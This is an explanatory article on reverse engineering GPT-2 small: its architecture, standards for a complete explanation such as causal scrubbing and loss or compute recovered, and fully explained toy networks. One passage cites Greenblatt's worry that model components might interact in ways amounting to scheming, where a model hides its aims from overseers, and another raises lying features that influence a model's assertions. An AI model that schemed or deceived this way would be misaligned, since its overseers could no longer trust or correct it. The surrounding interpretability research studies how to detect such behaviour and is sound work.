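# GPT-2 small as a test of complete reverse engineering: what has been explained, what has not, and what follows for larger models

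## GPT-2 small and its parts

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in February 2019. It is a neural network with about 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The model is tiny by 2026 standards and matters today mainly to mechanistic interpretability, a field whose researchers try to reverse engineer trained networks. They start from the parameters and work towards an account of the computation that a person can follow, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They have studied GPT-2 small closely since about 2021 and have explained many pieces of it, but nobody has explained the whole model.

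### Why researchers settled on it

GPT-2 small is the smallest of four models that OpenAI trained with the same design. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, but the company withheld it for fear of misuse and initially published only the smallest. It released larger versions in stages from May 2019. The accompanying paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* by Radford, Wu and colleagues, mistakenly lists the small model at 117 million parameters. OpenAI's follow-up six months later gives the correct figure of 124 million. All four models learned to predict text from WebText, slightly over 8 million documents (40 gigabytes) that OpenAI gathered by following links from Reddit posts with about three or more upvotes.

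Anyone can download the weights of GPT-2 small. A port of the model, Lucid's *GPT-2 Small*, takes up about 475 megabytes, so the model fits easily on a single ordinary GPU and a researcher can run thousands of experiments for little money. *Transformer Lens*, a widely used library, loads GPT-2 and lets the user record, edit, remove or replace any internal value while the model runs. Riemenschneider (2024), in *GPT-2 small*, also built a session of a university course on mechanistic interpretability around the model.

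GPT-2 small also produces real English, which the toy networks in much interpretability research do not, but OpenAI's claims about coherent page-long samples concern the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the Children's Book Test, where a model picks a missing word from ten candidates, Radford and colleagues measured 87.65% accuracy on common nouns for the small model, against 93.30% for the largest and 85.7% for the previous record. The gap between the two models is wider on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a final word that depends on long context, where the small model scored 45.99% and the largest scored 63.24%.

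### One prompt from start to finish

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D". A good continuation is "urs", the next fragment of the name.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. The vocabulary comes from byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. Common words become single tokens, usually with the preceding space attached, while rarer words are split into several. Here "Dursley" becomes " D", "urs" and "ley", and the whole prompt is eleven tokens long. The model can process up to 1,024 tokens at once.

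The model then looks up each token in an embedding matrix, a table with one row of 768 numbers per vocabulary entry. It adds a second row of 768 numbers that depends only on the token's position, from first to 1,024th. At this point the vectors for the two copies of " D" differ only because of their positions, and neither contains information about the neighbouring tokens.

These vectors start off what researchers call the residual stream. There is one stream vector per position, and the model updates it in twelve layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, or MLP:

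stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Each block adds to the stream without overwriting it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. They also point out that its 768 coordinates have no special meaning, since rotating the whole space and every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged (setting aside normalization). A researcher who wants to know what a stream vector contains therefore has to find the meaningful directions first.

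Before each block, the model normalizes a copy of the stream vector. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. GPT-2 small does this 25 times, twice in each layer and once at the end. Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their equations because it merges into the neighbouring weights, up to a variable scaling. The simplification is not exact, because that scaling depends on everything in the stream at that position.

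Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Each layer has twelve attention heads working in parallel, each with 64 internal dimensions (768 divided by 12). For every position, a head multiplies the normalized vector x by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. To update position i, it compares the query there with the key at every position j up to and including i:

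score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √64

A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights A(i, j) that sum to one. The head then adds to the stream at position i

the sum over j of A(i, j) · W_O W_V x(j)

where W_V produces the value and W_O converts it back to 768 numbers. (Small constant terms, the biases, are left out here.) When researchers say that a head "attends to" a token, they mean that A is large there. The query and key matrices settle where the head attends, and W_V and W_O settle what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study the two separately, and call them the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

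In the Dursley prompt, two heads in different layers can together predict "urs". At the position of "urs", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and adds the information "the previous token was D" to the stream. At the end of the prompt, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, has a query that matches this information. It attends to "urs" and copies it, which raises the probability of "urs" as the next token. This requires at least two layers because nothing at the position of "urs" records the previous token until the first head has acted. Nanda reports in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that researchers have found induction heads in every model they have examined with more than one layer, up to at least 13 billion parameters.

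The MLP works on each position separately. It has 3,072 neurons per layer, and each neuron takes a weighted sum of the 768 normalized numbers, passes it through a curve called GELU, which mostly suppresses negative values and lets positive ones through, and uses the result to scale a fixed vector that it adds to the stream:

MLP output = the sum over neurons n of GELU(w_n · x + b_n) · v_n, plus a constant

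The activation function acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons, unlike individual coordinates of the residual stream, are at least candidates for meaningful units.

After the twelfth layer, the model normalizes the last position's vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Apart from the normalization, the calculation of the logits is linear, so a researcher can work out how much any head or neuron directly added to the logit of "urs". Researchers can also apply the same calculation earlier, say after layer 6, to see which tokens score highest at that stage. This technique is called the logit lens and was first used in 2020, on GPT-2.

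The embedding also has a direct route to the output that bypasses every layer. Elhage and colleagues find that in the models they study, this route often helps predict simple word pairs, such as "Barack Obama". GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so its direct route can hardly favour "Obama" after "Barack" without also favouring "Barack" after "Obama". The layers therefore have to supply much of the information about word order.

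### Where the parameters are

The paper by Radford and colleagues gives the number of layers and the width of the stream but not the number of heads or the width of the MLP. The documentation of MosaicML, a company that built its own version at this size, lists 12 heads and 3,072 neurons per layer, and the remaining figures can be calculated.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
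| Token and position embeddings | (50,257 + 1,024) × 768 | 39,383,808 | 31.6% |
| Attention | 12 layers × (4 × 768 × 768 + 4 × 768 biases) | 28,348,416 | 22.8% |
| MLPs | 12 layers × (2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768 biases) | 56,669,184 | 45.5% |
| Layer normalization | 25 × 2 × 768 | 38,400 | 0.03% |
| Total | | 124,439,808 | |

The unembedding adds nothing, because it reuses the token embeddings. A separate output matrix would have brought the total to about 163 million.

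GPT-2 small has 12 × 12 = 144 attention heads and 12 × 3,072 = 36,864 MLP neurons. A head has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, 128 times as many as a neuron, which has 2 × 768 = 1,536. Explaining one head may therefore involve much more than explaining one neuron, so a simple count of explained components can be misleading.

Attention is the part researchers have studied most, but it holds under a quarter of the weights, or a third if the embeddings are excluded. This imbalance goes back to the start of the field's work on transformers, the family of networks to which GPT-2 belongs. Elhage and colleagues mostly analyzed small models without MLPs, partly because attention posed new problems and partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far", which they called a major weakness of their work.

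### The basic terms

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally. "This text is Python code" could be a feature. Nanda calls the idea fuzzy, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without committing firmly to any. Most work assumes that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations (the values the network computes on a given input). Under this assumption, if features f and g are present with strengths a and b, the activation vector is a times the direction of f plus b times the direction of g.

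Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. The embedding shows why one would expect it: 50,257 tokens have to share a space of 768 dimensions. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so a feature that is present makes others look slightly present as well. Elhage and colleagues built a very small network to see when this trade is worthwhile. It compresses a list of feature values x into fewer numbers and tries to recover the list:

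x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here W is a learned matrix, b is a learned bias, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the network had two dimensions for five features that were usually all present, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, which caused interference between them. Nanda explains why this can work using two features at opposite ends of one direction. If each is present 1% of the time, independently of the other, the arrangement is useful on about 2% of inputs and fails only on the 0.01% where both occur. How far results from such toy networks apply to real models is a separate question, as the 2022 paper acknowledges.

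A component is polysemantic if it has several unrelated roles, like a neuron that activates on both pictures of dice and pictures of poets. Superposition makes some neurons polysemantic, but neurons can also be polysemantic without it. For example, a layer could have as many features as neurons, or fewer, and still spread each feature over several neurons. Rotating the activation space would then separate the features cleanly, which no rotation can do for features in superposition.

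A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour; the pair of heads that completes "Dursley" is an example. Rai and colleagues explain that the term first meant connections between features, and that later authors extended it to connections between whole heads or layers. The wider usage is convenient because a head is easy to identify and a feature often is not. It also lets someone name every part of a circuit without saying what information passes between the parts.

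Ablation means replacing a component's output with something uninformative to see what depends on it. A researcher might set the output of the induction head to zero and measure how far the probability of "urs" falls. The replacement can also be the component's average output or its output on another input, and the choice can change the result.

### The research from 2021 to 2026

Work on GPT-2 small and similar models falls roughly into phases that overlap considerably. The circuits phase began in December 2021 with the framework of Elhage and colleagues. In 2022 and 2023, researchers looked for the components behind single behaviours, most famously the way GPT-2 small picks the indirect object of a sentence.

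The dictionary phase grew out of "Toy Models of Superposition" (September 2022). From 2023, researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. By 2024 they were applying related methods to the computation inside MLP layers. Weight decomposition, which splits a model's parameters into simple parts, became a distinct line of work around 2025 and continues in 2026.

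## What would count as a complete explanation

Interpretability researchers have not agreed on what a complete explanation of a network would be. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes the field's goal as "intelligible algorithms that are faithful simplifications" of a model's low-level details. Such an explanation has to be simple enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to match what the network does. These requirements conflict because a more accurate explanation is usually longer.

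The competing standards are easier to compare on a very small network. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a network that takes three numbers and has to determine whether at least one of the first two is above 3. According to the proposed explanation, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D returns "true" if either check succeeds. In this explanation, the third number and another component, C, don't affect the output.

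### A label for every component

The least demanding standard is a short description of each component. GPT-2 small would need about 37,000 labels, one for each head and neuron. Researchers usually choose a label by looking at the inputs that activate a component most, and the label can be true but omit most of what the component does. For example, "Responds to large first numbers" is true of A but omits the threshold, so nobody could work out the network's answers from it.

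*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a written dialogue, discusses a neuron that activates on French text. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, both of Redwood Research, were sceptical of the field, and Neel Nanda defended it. Shlegeris objected that the neuron might do something inexplicable that happens to occur only in French. Greenblatt added that a model may have many neurons that look like this, and they can't all be doing the same thing, so much of each neuron's usefulness probably lies in activity that the label "French" doesn't predict. Nanda largely agreed, and said he had meant the neuron only as evidence that models have more structure than chance would produce.

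They had a similar exchange about induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Shlegeris first guessed that "they do induction" might be less than 1% of an explanation. Nanda then asked how much performance would remain if code that does strict induction replaced the heads, and Shlegeris raised his estimate to between 10% and 20% of the loss. Greenblatt thought this fit Redwood's experiments. The estimate may have changed so much because the first guess wasn't based on a defined measure.

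### A replacement that performs as well

Nanda's question suggests a stricter standard, which is to run the explanation in place of the model, or of one component, and see how much worse the predictions become. This is usually measured by the loss, which is lower when predictions are better. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text.

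A raw loss is hard to interpret, so researchers place it on a scale between the full model and a version with the relevant part ablated:

fraction of loss recovered = (ablated loss − explanation's loss) / (ablated loss − full model's loss)

Suppose the full model has a loss of 3.2, the explanation 3.9, and a model with its components replaced by their average outputs 10. (These numbers are invented.) The explanation recovers (10 − 3.9) / (10 − 3.2) = 6.1 / 6.8, or about 90%. Almost any sensible explanation would score well on this measure, because a loss of 10 is barely better than the 10.8 that comes from guessing uniformly among 50,257 tokens. A simple table that predicts each token from the one before it might have a loss of 5.5. With that table as the zero point, the same explanation scores (5.5 − 3.9) / (5.5 − 3.2) = 1.6 / 2.3, or about 70%. The explanation typically gives the correct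 next token only about half the probability that the model does (a ratio of e^−0.7), which isn't obvious from either percentage.

Greenblatt prefers to compare the explanation with the model's own training. His measure, compute recovered, is the share of the original training compute at which the model was already as good as the explanation is now:

compute recovered = compute needed to reach the explanation's loss / compute needed to reach the full model's loss

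Measuring the compute recovered is much stricter than measuring the loss recovered, because loss falls quickly early in training and each later improvement takes far more compute than the one before. Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.35 in the relevant range. The gap between the explanation's loss of 3.9 and the model's 3.2 would then correspond to a hundredfold difference in compute, so the explanation that recovered 90% of the loss would recover 1% of the compute. This measure avoids the choice of an ablated baseline but requires a reliable curve of loss against compute. It also doesn't identify what is missing, since an explanation and an early version of the model can have the same loss and get different things right.

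Both measures depend only on how good the predictions are, so an exact copy of the network would score 100% without explaining it. One remedy is surprise accounting, which penalizes an explanation for its length as well as for the errors it leaves. A short replacement can also be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose that in the three-number network, A actually checks the second number and B the first, the reverse of what the explanation says. A program that returns "true" if either of those numbers is above 3 would still match the network on every input.

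### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing would reveal that mistake. Researchers work out which internal values would be interchangeable if the explanation were correct, swap them all at once, and check whether performance holds. For example, in the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), the first number is above 3, so if that is all A checks, its output on one input can replace its output on the other. The output of C can come from any input.

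The procedure runs backwards from the network's output:

1. Pick a reference input at random.
2. For each component that feeds into the output and has a role in the explanation, pick another random input on which that role gives the same result. For A, this is any input whose first number is on the same side of 3.
3. Give the components without a role their values from one further random input, with no restriction.
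4. Do the same for whatever feeds into the components with a role, back to the beginning of the network, then compute the output from this mixture.

Repeating this for many reference inputs and averaging the loss gives the explanation a single score. In the version with A and B reversed, suppose the reference is (5, 1, 7), for which the right answer is "true". The explanation allows A's output to come from (8, 0, 4) and B's from (2, 0, 6). But A actually checks the 0 in its input, and B checks the 2 in its own, so the network wrongly returns "false" and the explanation's score gets worse.

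Redwood Research took replacement values from other real inputs because the usual alternatives, zeros and averages, can push a network into states it never normally reaches. The replacement is meant to test the claim that a component carries no relevant information about the input, which is a separate question from whether the network could still work without that component.

The team tried the method on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Two explanations that detailed only some of the pathways recovered 88% and 84% of the performance. One that detailed all of them recovered 72%, because a more specific explanation permits more swaps, in this case combining up to 51 inputs in a single run. The team also tested the method on induction in a two-layer model without MLPs, using text on which induction is likely to help. The textbook account,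 in which the head matches only a single token, recovered 35%. The team raised this to 86% by expanding the account to let the head match three consecutive tokens and to include several other routes for information.

These percentages need careful reading because Redwood set 0% at the loss the network would have if someone shuffled the correct answers. In the parentheses experiment, the explanation that scored 72% had a loss of 1.22, which puts the zero point at about 4.4. A model that ignored its input and always reported the overall frequency of balanced sequences would have a loss of 0.57 and score about 87% on this scale. The explanation probably captures more of the mechanism than that constant guess does, since a few confident errors can raise this kind of loss sharply. But we can't establish that from the score alone, and one member of the team later admitted to being "pretty confused"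 about how to interpret such numbers.

A false explanation can also pass. If A merely copied the first number and D did all the comparing, swapping a 5 for an 8 would still change nothing, and the claim that A does the checking would survive. More generally, *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* says that the method cannot determine whether an explanation is specific enough. It also reports false passes in which swaps improved some predictions and worsened others, leaving the average unchanged. The available data also limit what the test can show. If the first and third numbers were always equal in the test inputs, no swap could reveal which of them A reads. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* finds that each of the three methods it covers accepts some explanations that others reject, so none is simply better than the others.

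Shlegeris, reviewing the work in January 2024, still thought the test was the most reasonable measure of how much of a behaviour someone has explained. He wrote that the poor scores had helped persuade Redwood to give up interpretability within months. In his view, nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model larger than a toy. He suspected that others avoided the test partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

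### Whether 99% is necessary

None of these measures has a set threshold for a complete explanation. In the dialogue, Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that the threshold has to be very high for a powerful model. Shlegeris points out that GPT-2 small already covers most of the distance in loss between mean ablation and GPT-4. Suppose a strong model has a loss of 2.0, GPT-2 small 3.2 and the ablated model 10. GPT-2 small then covers 6.8 / 8, or 85%, of the distance. Someone could therefore explain 85% of the strong model's performance without explaining anything that GPT-2 small cannot do, and the abilities that make the strong model dangerous or useful would all be in the other 15%.

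Greenblatt estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98% of the loss performs no better than GPT-3.5, even when single-word or word-pair statistics set the zero point. He called this a ballpark figure that he should double-check, and settled on about 99% as the threshold for large models. Shlegeris spoke of "many nines of reliability". Nanda's best example at the time, a single attention head in GPT-2 small, reached 77% under a loose explanation and 30–40% under a more specific one.

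Nanda found the point compelling but gave two replies. He thought that the safety-relevant difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lies mostly in a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong. Those places would barely affect an average over all text, and a researcher who explained them could leave much of the rest unexplained. He also cited research suggesting that larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in predicting more tokens almost perfectly, although the models in that research were much smaller than GPT-3.5.

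His other reply was that ablation does damage of its own. Replacing a component's output can change the scaling in layer normalization, or remove one of two heads that normally cancel each other out. Some of the missing performance may therefore come from the test rather than a gap in the explanation. Shlegeris was unconvinced, and asked why the error would not mean that the explanation is wrong in some important way. Greenblatt was open in principle to retraining the rest of the model around the explanation, which could help separate the two possibilities. Nanda accepted that a different algorithm hidden in an unexplained 50% would be very bad.

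In a comment on the dialogue, Arthur Conmy extended the first reply, arguing that if researchers judge an explanation on a narrow task, its performance on all text doesn't matter. Greenblatt agreed that recovering 80% of GPT-4's performance would be interesting on a task where GPT-3.5 does half as well. He expected this to be much harder than recovering 80% of the loss on web text, because a task such as programming requires many things to go right at once.

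These replies reasonably defend partial explanations, but a complete explanation also has to cover the unimportant places. It's also unclear whether an explanation can reach 99% and remain simple. Rohin Shah reported in the comments that existing ways of finding circuits reach 99% only by including a large fraction of the model, and he guessed that models really are that messy. John Wentworth expected the opposite and blamed primitive methods.

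The 99% figure doesn't carry over directly to GPT-2 small, because it comes from the gap between two much larger models. Later in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Greenblatt notes that in a smaller model a given percentage of loss corresponds to a larger share of the training compute. He also says he would be very impressed if someone could explain arbitrary components of GPT-2 medium, the next size up, so well that treating every component the same way would leave a model as good as GPT-2 small.

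### A list of every feature

Some researchers want a complete explanation because they hope to show that a model will never do certain things. Tests on sample inputs can't show this, since the model may behave differently on untested inputs. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) suggests that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over". In an approach called enumerative safety, someone could go through the list, find the dangerous features and check what they affect. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative.

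In the three-number network, the list would have three entries: first number above 3, second number above 3, and either above 3. None involves the third number, so if the list is complete, the third number never matters. Suppose the network also has a feature that activates only when the third number is exactly 1,000 and that reverses the answer. If the list omitted that feature, the fraction of loss recovered on ordinary inputs would still be close to 100%, but the guarantee that the third number never matters would be false. Nanda thought enumerative safety would need something like 99.9% for this sort of reason, and was pessimistic about it. Shlegeris doubted there was a single threshold, and preferred to ask how much each additional share of explained features should raise confidence that the model is safe.

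A language model has to represent lying to predict stories about liars, so the absence of a "lying" feature would be the wrong thing to look for. Someone would need to show that no such feature influences the model's own assertions, which requires knowing how features are connected as well as which features exist.

The approach also assumes that a model's activations consist entirely of separate features that someone could list. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that strong versions of this assumption are probably false, and that listing features may then be a poor strategy. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, Lucius Bushnaq gave the example of a model that draws animals using fifty internal quantities, such as furriness and tail length. A method that looks for rarely active features might find "giraffe", "elephant" and so on. Each would match something real in the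 data, but the drawing part of the model does not use a giraffe feature. Given the right fifty values, it would draw a unicorn, which would not appear in a list of the animals in the data. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that language models are different because they do a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. A list of rarely active features may suit them better, even if the model handles each task with a few quantities that vary together.

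Greenblatt was more doubtful. He said that even if someone explained 100% of a model as a huge program with understandable variables, the parts might interact in unforeseen ways that amount to scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. He thought such evidence was unlikely to shift the odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten.

### A person who can answer any question

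Under the most demanding standard, a person fully understands a model if they can correctly answer any question about it without delegating the work to another system. Anyone who has read the explanation of the three-number network meets this standard. They know what happens if the second number rises from 2 to 9, or if somebody deletes C.

A commenter on OpenAI researcher Leo Gao's post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) argues that a complete explanation of a real AI system is "an unattainable goal", because models absorb more of the world's detail than any human can hold in mind. The commenter says that plenty of time to look things up wouldn't help, because being certain of one answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires all the detail. Good but fallible arguments are a more realistic goal. But they are unreliable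 in practice, because models sometimes compensate for damaged components and some attention heads counteract others. The commenter also questions whether this more modest goal is still ambitious.

The objection is persuasive if a complete explanation requires one person to understand all of GPT-2 small at once. Reading its 124 million parameters at one per second, eight hours a day, would take almost twelve years. The objection is weaker against a written account that people can consult piece by piece, because an automatic test of the whole account could rule out much of the possible hidden structure, at least on the kinds of text tested. A sensible definition of a complete explanation of GPT-2 small is therefore an account that a person can follow at any point they choose to examine, and that covers ordinary text as well as selected prompts. When researchers make every swap the account permits,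 the model should still perform as well as one trained with nearly as much compute as the original.

Current methods are a long way from this. Gao writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest metrics available. He gives no table of results, so this is an expert's summary and not a measurement. It's compatible with Redwood's much higher scores if he means whole models, since those scores were for single behaviours in tiny networks and had a lenient zero point. Gao names two promising kinds of test. One replaces a feature's activations with values simulated from its written description, and the other is causal scrubbing or a successor. In the meantime, he says, researchers have to use weaker metrics to make progress, and they have little incentive to adopt stricter ones that would make new results look no more impressive than old ones. Nanda used to hope to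 reverse engineer models fully but now sees interpretability as one useful safety tool among many, according to the introduction to his July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin.

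## The smallest networks: where complete explanations succeed and stop

Researchers have come closest to complete explanations in small networks trained on a single mathematical task. Every input to such a task has an exact answer, and there are often few enough possible inputs to test them all. In the best-known case, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds two numbers modulo 113.

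### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network has four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and no layer normalization. Its layer sizes imply about 227,000 parameters, roughly 1/550 as many as GPT-2 small. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to get nearly all the others right. According to Nanda and colleagues, it does this in three steps:

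1. The embedding places each number a on a circle, as the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two positions into the position of a + b, using the school identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct.

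The network does this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer off by eight scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. If all five frequencies count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 in total and the right one scores 5.

The evidence for this account is unusually thorough. The matrix that leads from the neurons to the output consists almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, with a remainder under 0.55% of its size. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula in one frequency accounts for over 85% of each neuron's variance. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Restricting the neurons' output to the ten directions halved the loss. Removing those directions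 raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

The account also helped explain how the network learned. The network memorized its training examples within about 1,400 passes over the data but began to answer new ones correctly only after about 10,000, a delay known as grokking. The team measured the five frequencies separately from everything else and found that the rotation method had been developing gradually for thousands of passes before the sudden improvement.

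The trigonometry proves that an ideal network of this design would always be right. The evidence that the trained network follows this design is a close fit and successful ablations. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's output scores with the formula in step 3, the loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Their explanation covers the algorithm but leaves out 79 neurons and about 5% of the variance of the output scores. It would still score over 100% on the fraction of loss recovered, because the formula does the task better than the network does.

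Their result also doesn't necessarily apply to other networks trained on the same task. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024), Zhong and colleagues (2023) named this method the "clock" and found that some networks learn a different one, the "pizza". A single network can also run several methods in parallel.

### Rival explanations of the same networks

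Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. Several teams have studied networks with one hidden layer trained to take two reorderings, x and y, and output the combined one.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) generalizes the rotation method. In its account, the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices and compares the product with each candidate answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) describes a different algorithm in the same kind of network. It reports neurons that respond to cosets, which are blocks of related reorderings, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place.

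Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both teams were right about individual neurons, since both patterns appeared in every network examined. But neither account fully explained how the neurons produce the answer together. The matrix account left the multiplication itself unexplained, and the coset account was compatible with many different weights, including some that would give wrong answers.

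Wu and colleagues filled the gap with a structure that both teams had missed. In the simplest case, the network uses five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each object, and a reordering of the objects swaps the vectors around. Each neuron belongs to a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and the score of a candidate answer is

score = − the sum over all pairs (b, b′) of (b · gb′) × ReLU(a · (b − b′))

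where a is a fixed vector and g is the reordering that separates the candidate from the right answer. If the candidate is right, g moves nothing. The product b · b′ is then 1 when the two vectors are the same and −1/4 otherwise (for vectors of length one). The pairs with a product of 1 drop out, because b − b′ is zero, and all the others add to the score or leave it unchanged. If the candidate is wrong, g moves some vectors, so some products of 1 land on pairs that do count, and the minus sign lowers the score.

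This account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional matrix version of S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs only 25 neurons, for the 5 × 5 pairs of vectors, while the other needs at least 100.

They then used their explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for the trained networks. A computer program builds an ideal network from the explanation and calculates the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the others. Because the score depends only on g, checking one pair of inputs is enough to cover all 14,400 pairs. The program then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. The program calculates the guaranteed minimum accuracy in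 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them and guaranteed nothing for about half. On inspection, many of the networks with no guarantee did not fit the explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors were missing. The team therefore claims to understand only about half of its networks. A proof based on the coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for all 100.

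The failed proof isn't strong evidence against the coset account, because the team had to translate an informal explanation into a formal one and may have done so too pessimistically. A more worrying result comes from repeating the interventions on the network's internal values that Stander and colleagues had used to support their account. When Wu and colleagues tried them on a network that cannot work as the account describes, the results also seemed to support it. Stander and colleagues had warned researchers to treat proposed mechanisms as theories until they have tested them thoroughly.

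Something similar is possible for modular addition. Wu and colleagues cite Yip and others (2024), who found that the neurons approximate an integral and used this finding to calculate limits on the network's error.

### Estimating accuracy from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has proposed a test that doesn't require a proof. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. ARC more or less fully understands one with 32 parameters, but has not managed to understand one with 432 as fully, despite substantial effort.

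For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means estimating its accuracy by deduction from its weights. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate. The usual alternative is sampling, which is running the network on random inputs and counting the right answers. This measures accuracy reliably but doesn't explain it.

One way to judge a mechanistic estimate is to compare its accuracy with that of sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate of its accuracy from 10,000 random inputs will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation should be no further off. Because a single estimate might be close by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered versions of the network.

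ARC's other method, surprise accounting, measures how much about the network's performance still looks like a coincidence. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines it as

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

and measures both in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. ARC's example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs that always outputs "true". There are 256 possible inputs, and without an explanation each could have gone either way, so the total is 256 bits. Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs. That observation costs one bit and reduces the total to about 107. On closer inspection, the bottom half of the circuit turns out to be the exact negation of the top half. It takes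 23 bits to check this gate by gate, and no surprise remains, because a statement or its negation is always true.

An explanation counts as a full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the amount of optimization that went into the network. For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks is 10 bits of optimization. A lookup table can meet this standard if the network has memorized its answers, but not if a shorter explanation exists.

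### The ten-parameter network

The smallest network that ARC works through finds the second-largest of two numbers, which is simply the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and reads the numbers one at a time:

new hidden values = ReLU(W × old hidden values + V × new number)

A final matrix turns the hidden values into one score per position. V has two entries and the other two matrices have four each, for a total of ten parameters.

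ARC used its analysis to build a version by hand that is always right and shows how the network works. After reading x₀, its neurons hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After reading x₁, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second position is the negative of that. With 3 and then 5, the scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first number.

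The trained network's weights have the same signs as the handmade network's but less tidy sizes. ReLU divides the plane of possible inputs into six wedges. Within each, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with both coefficients positive. In four wedges, the answer is right as long as the correct coefficient is the larger one. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and they match to about 1 part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only when x₀ and x₁ are close enough for this mismatch to change the answer. That happens for about 1 in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured. Finding this rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

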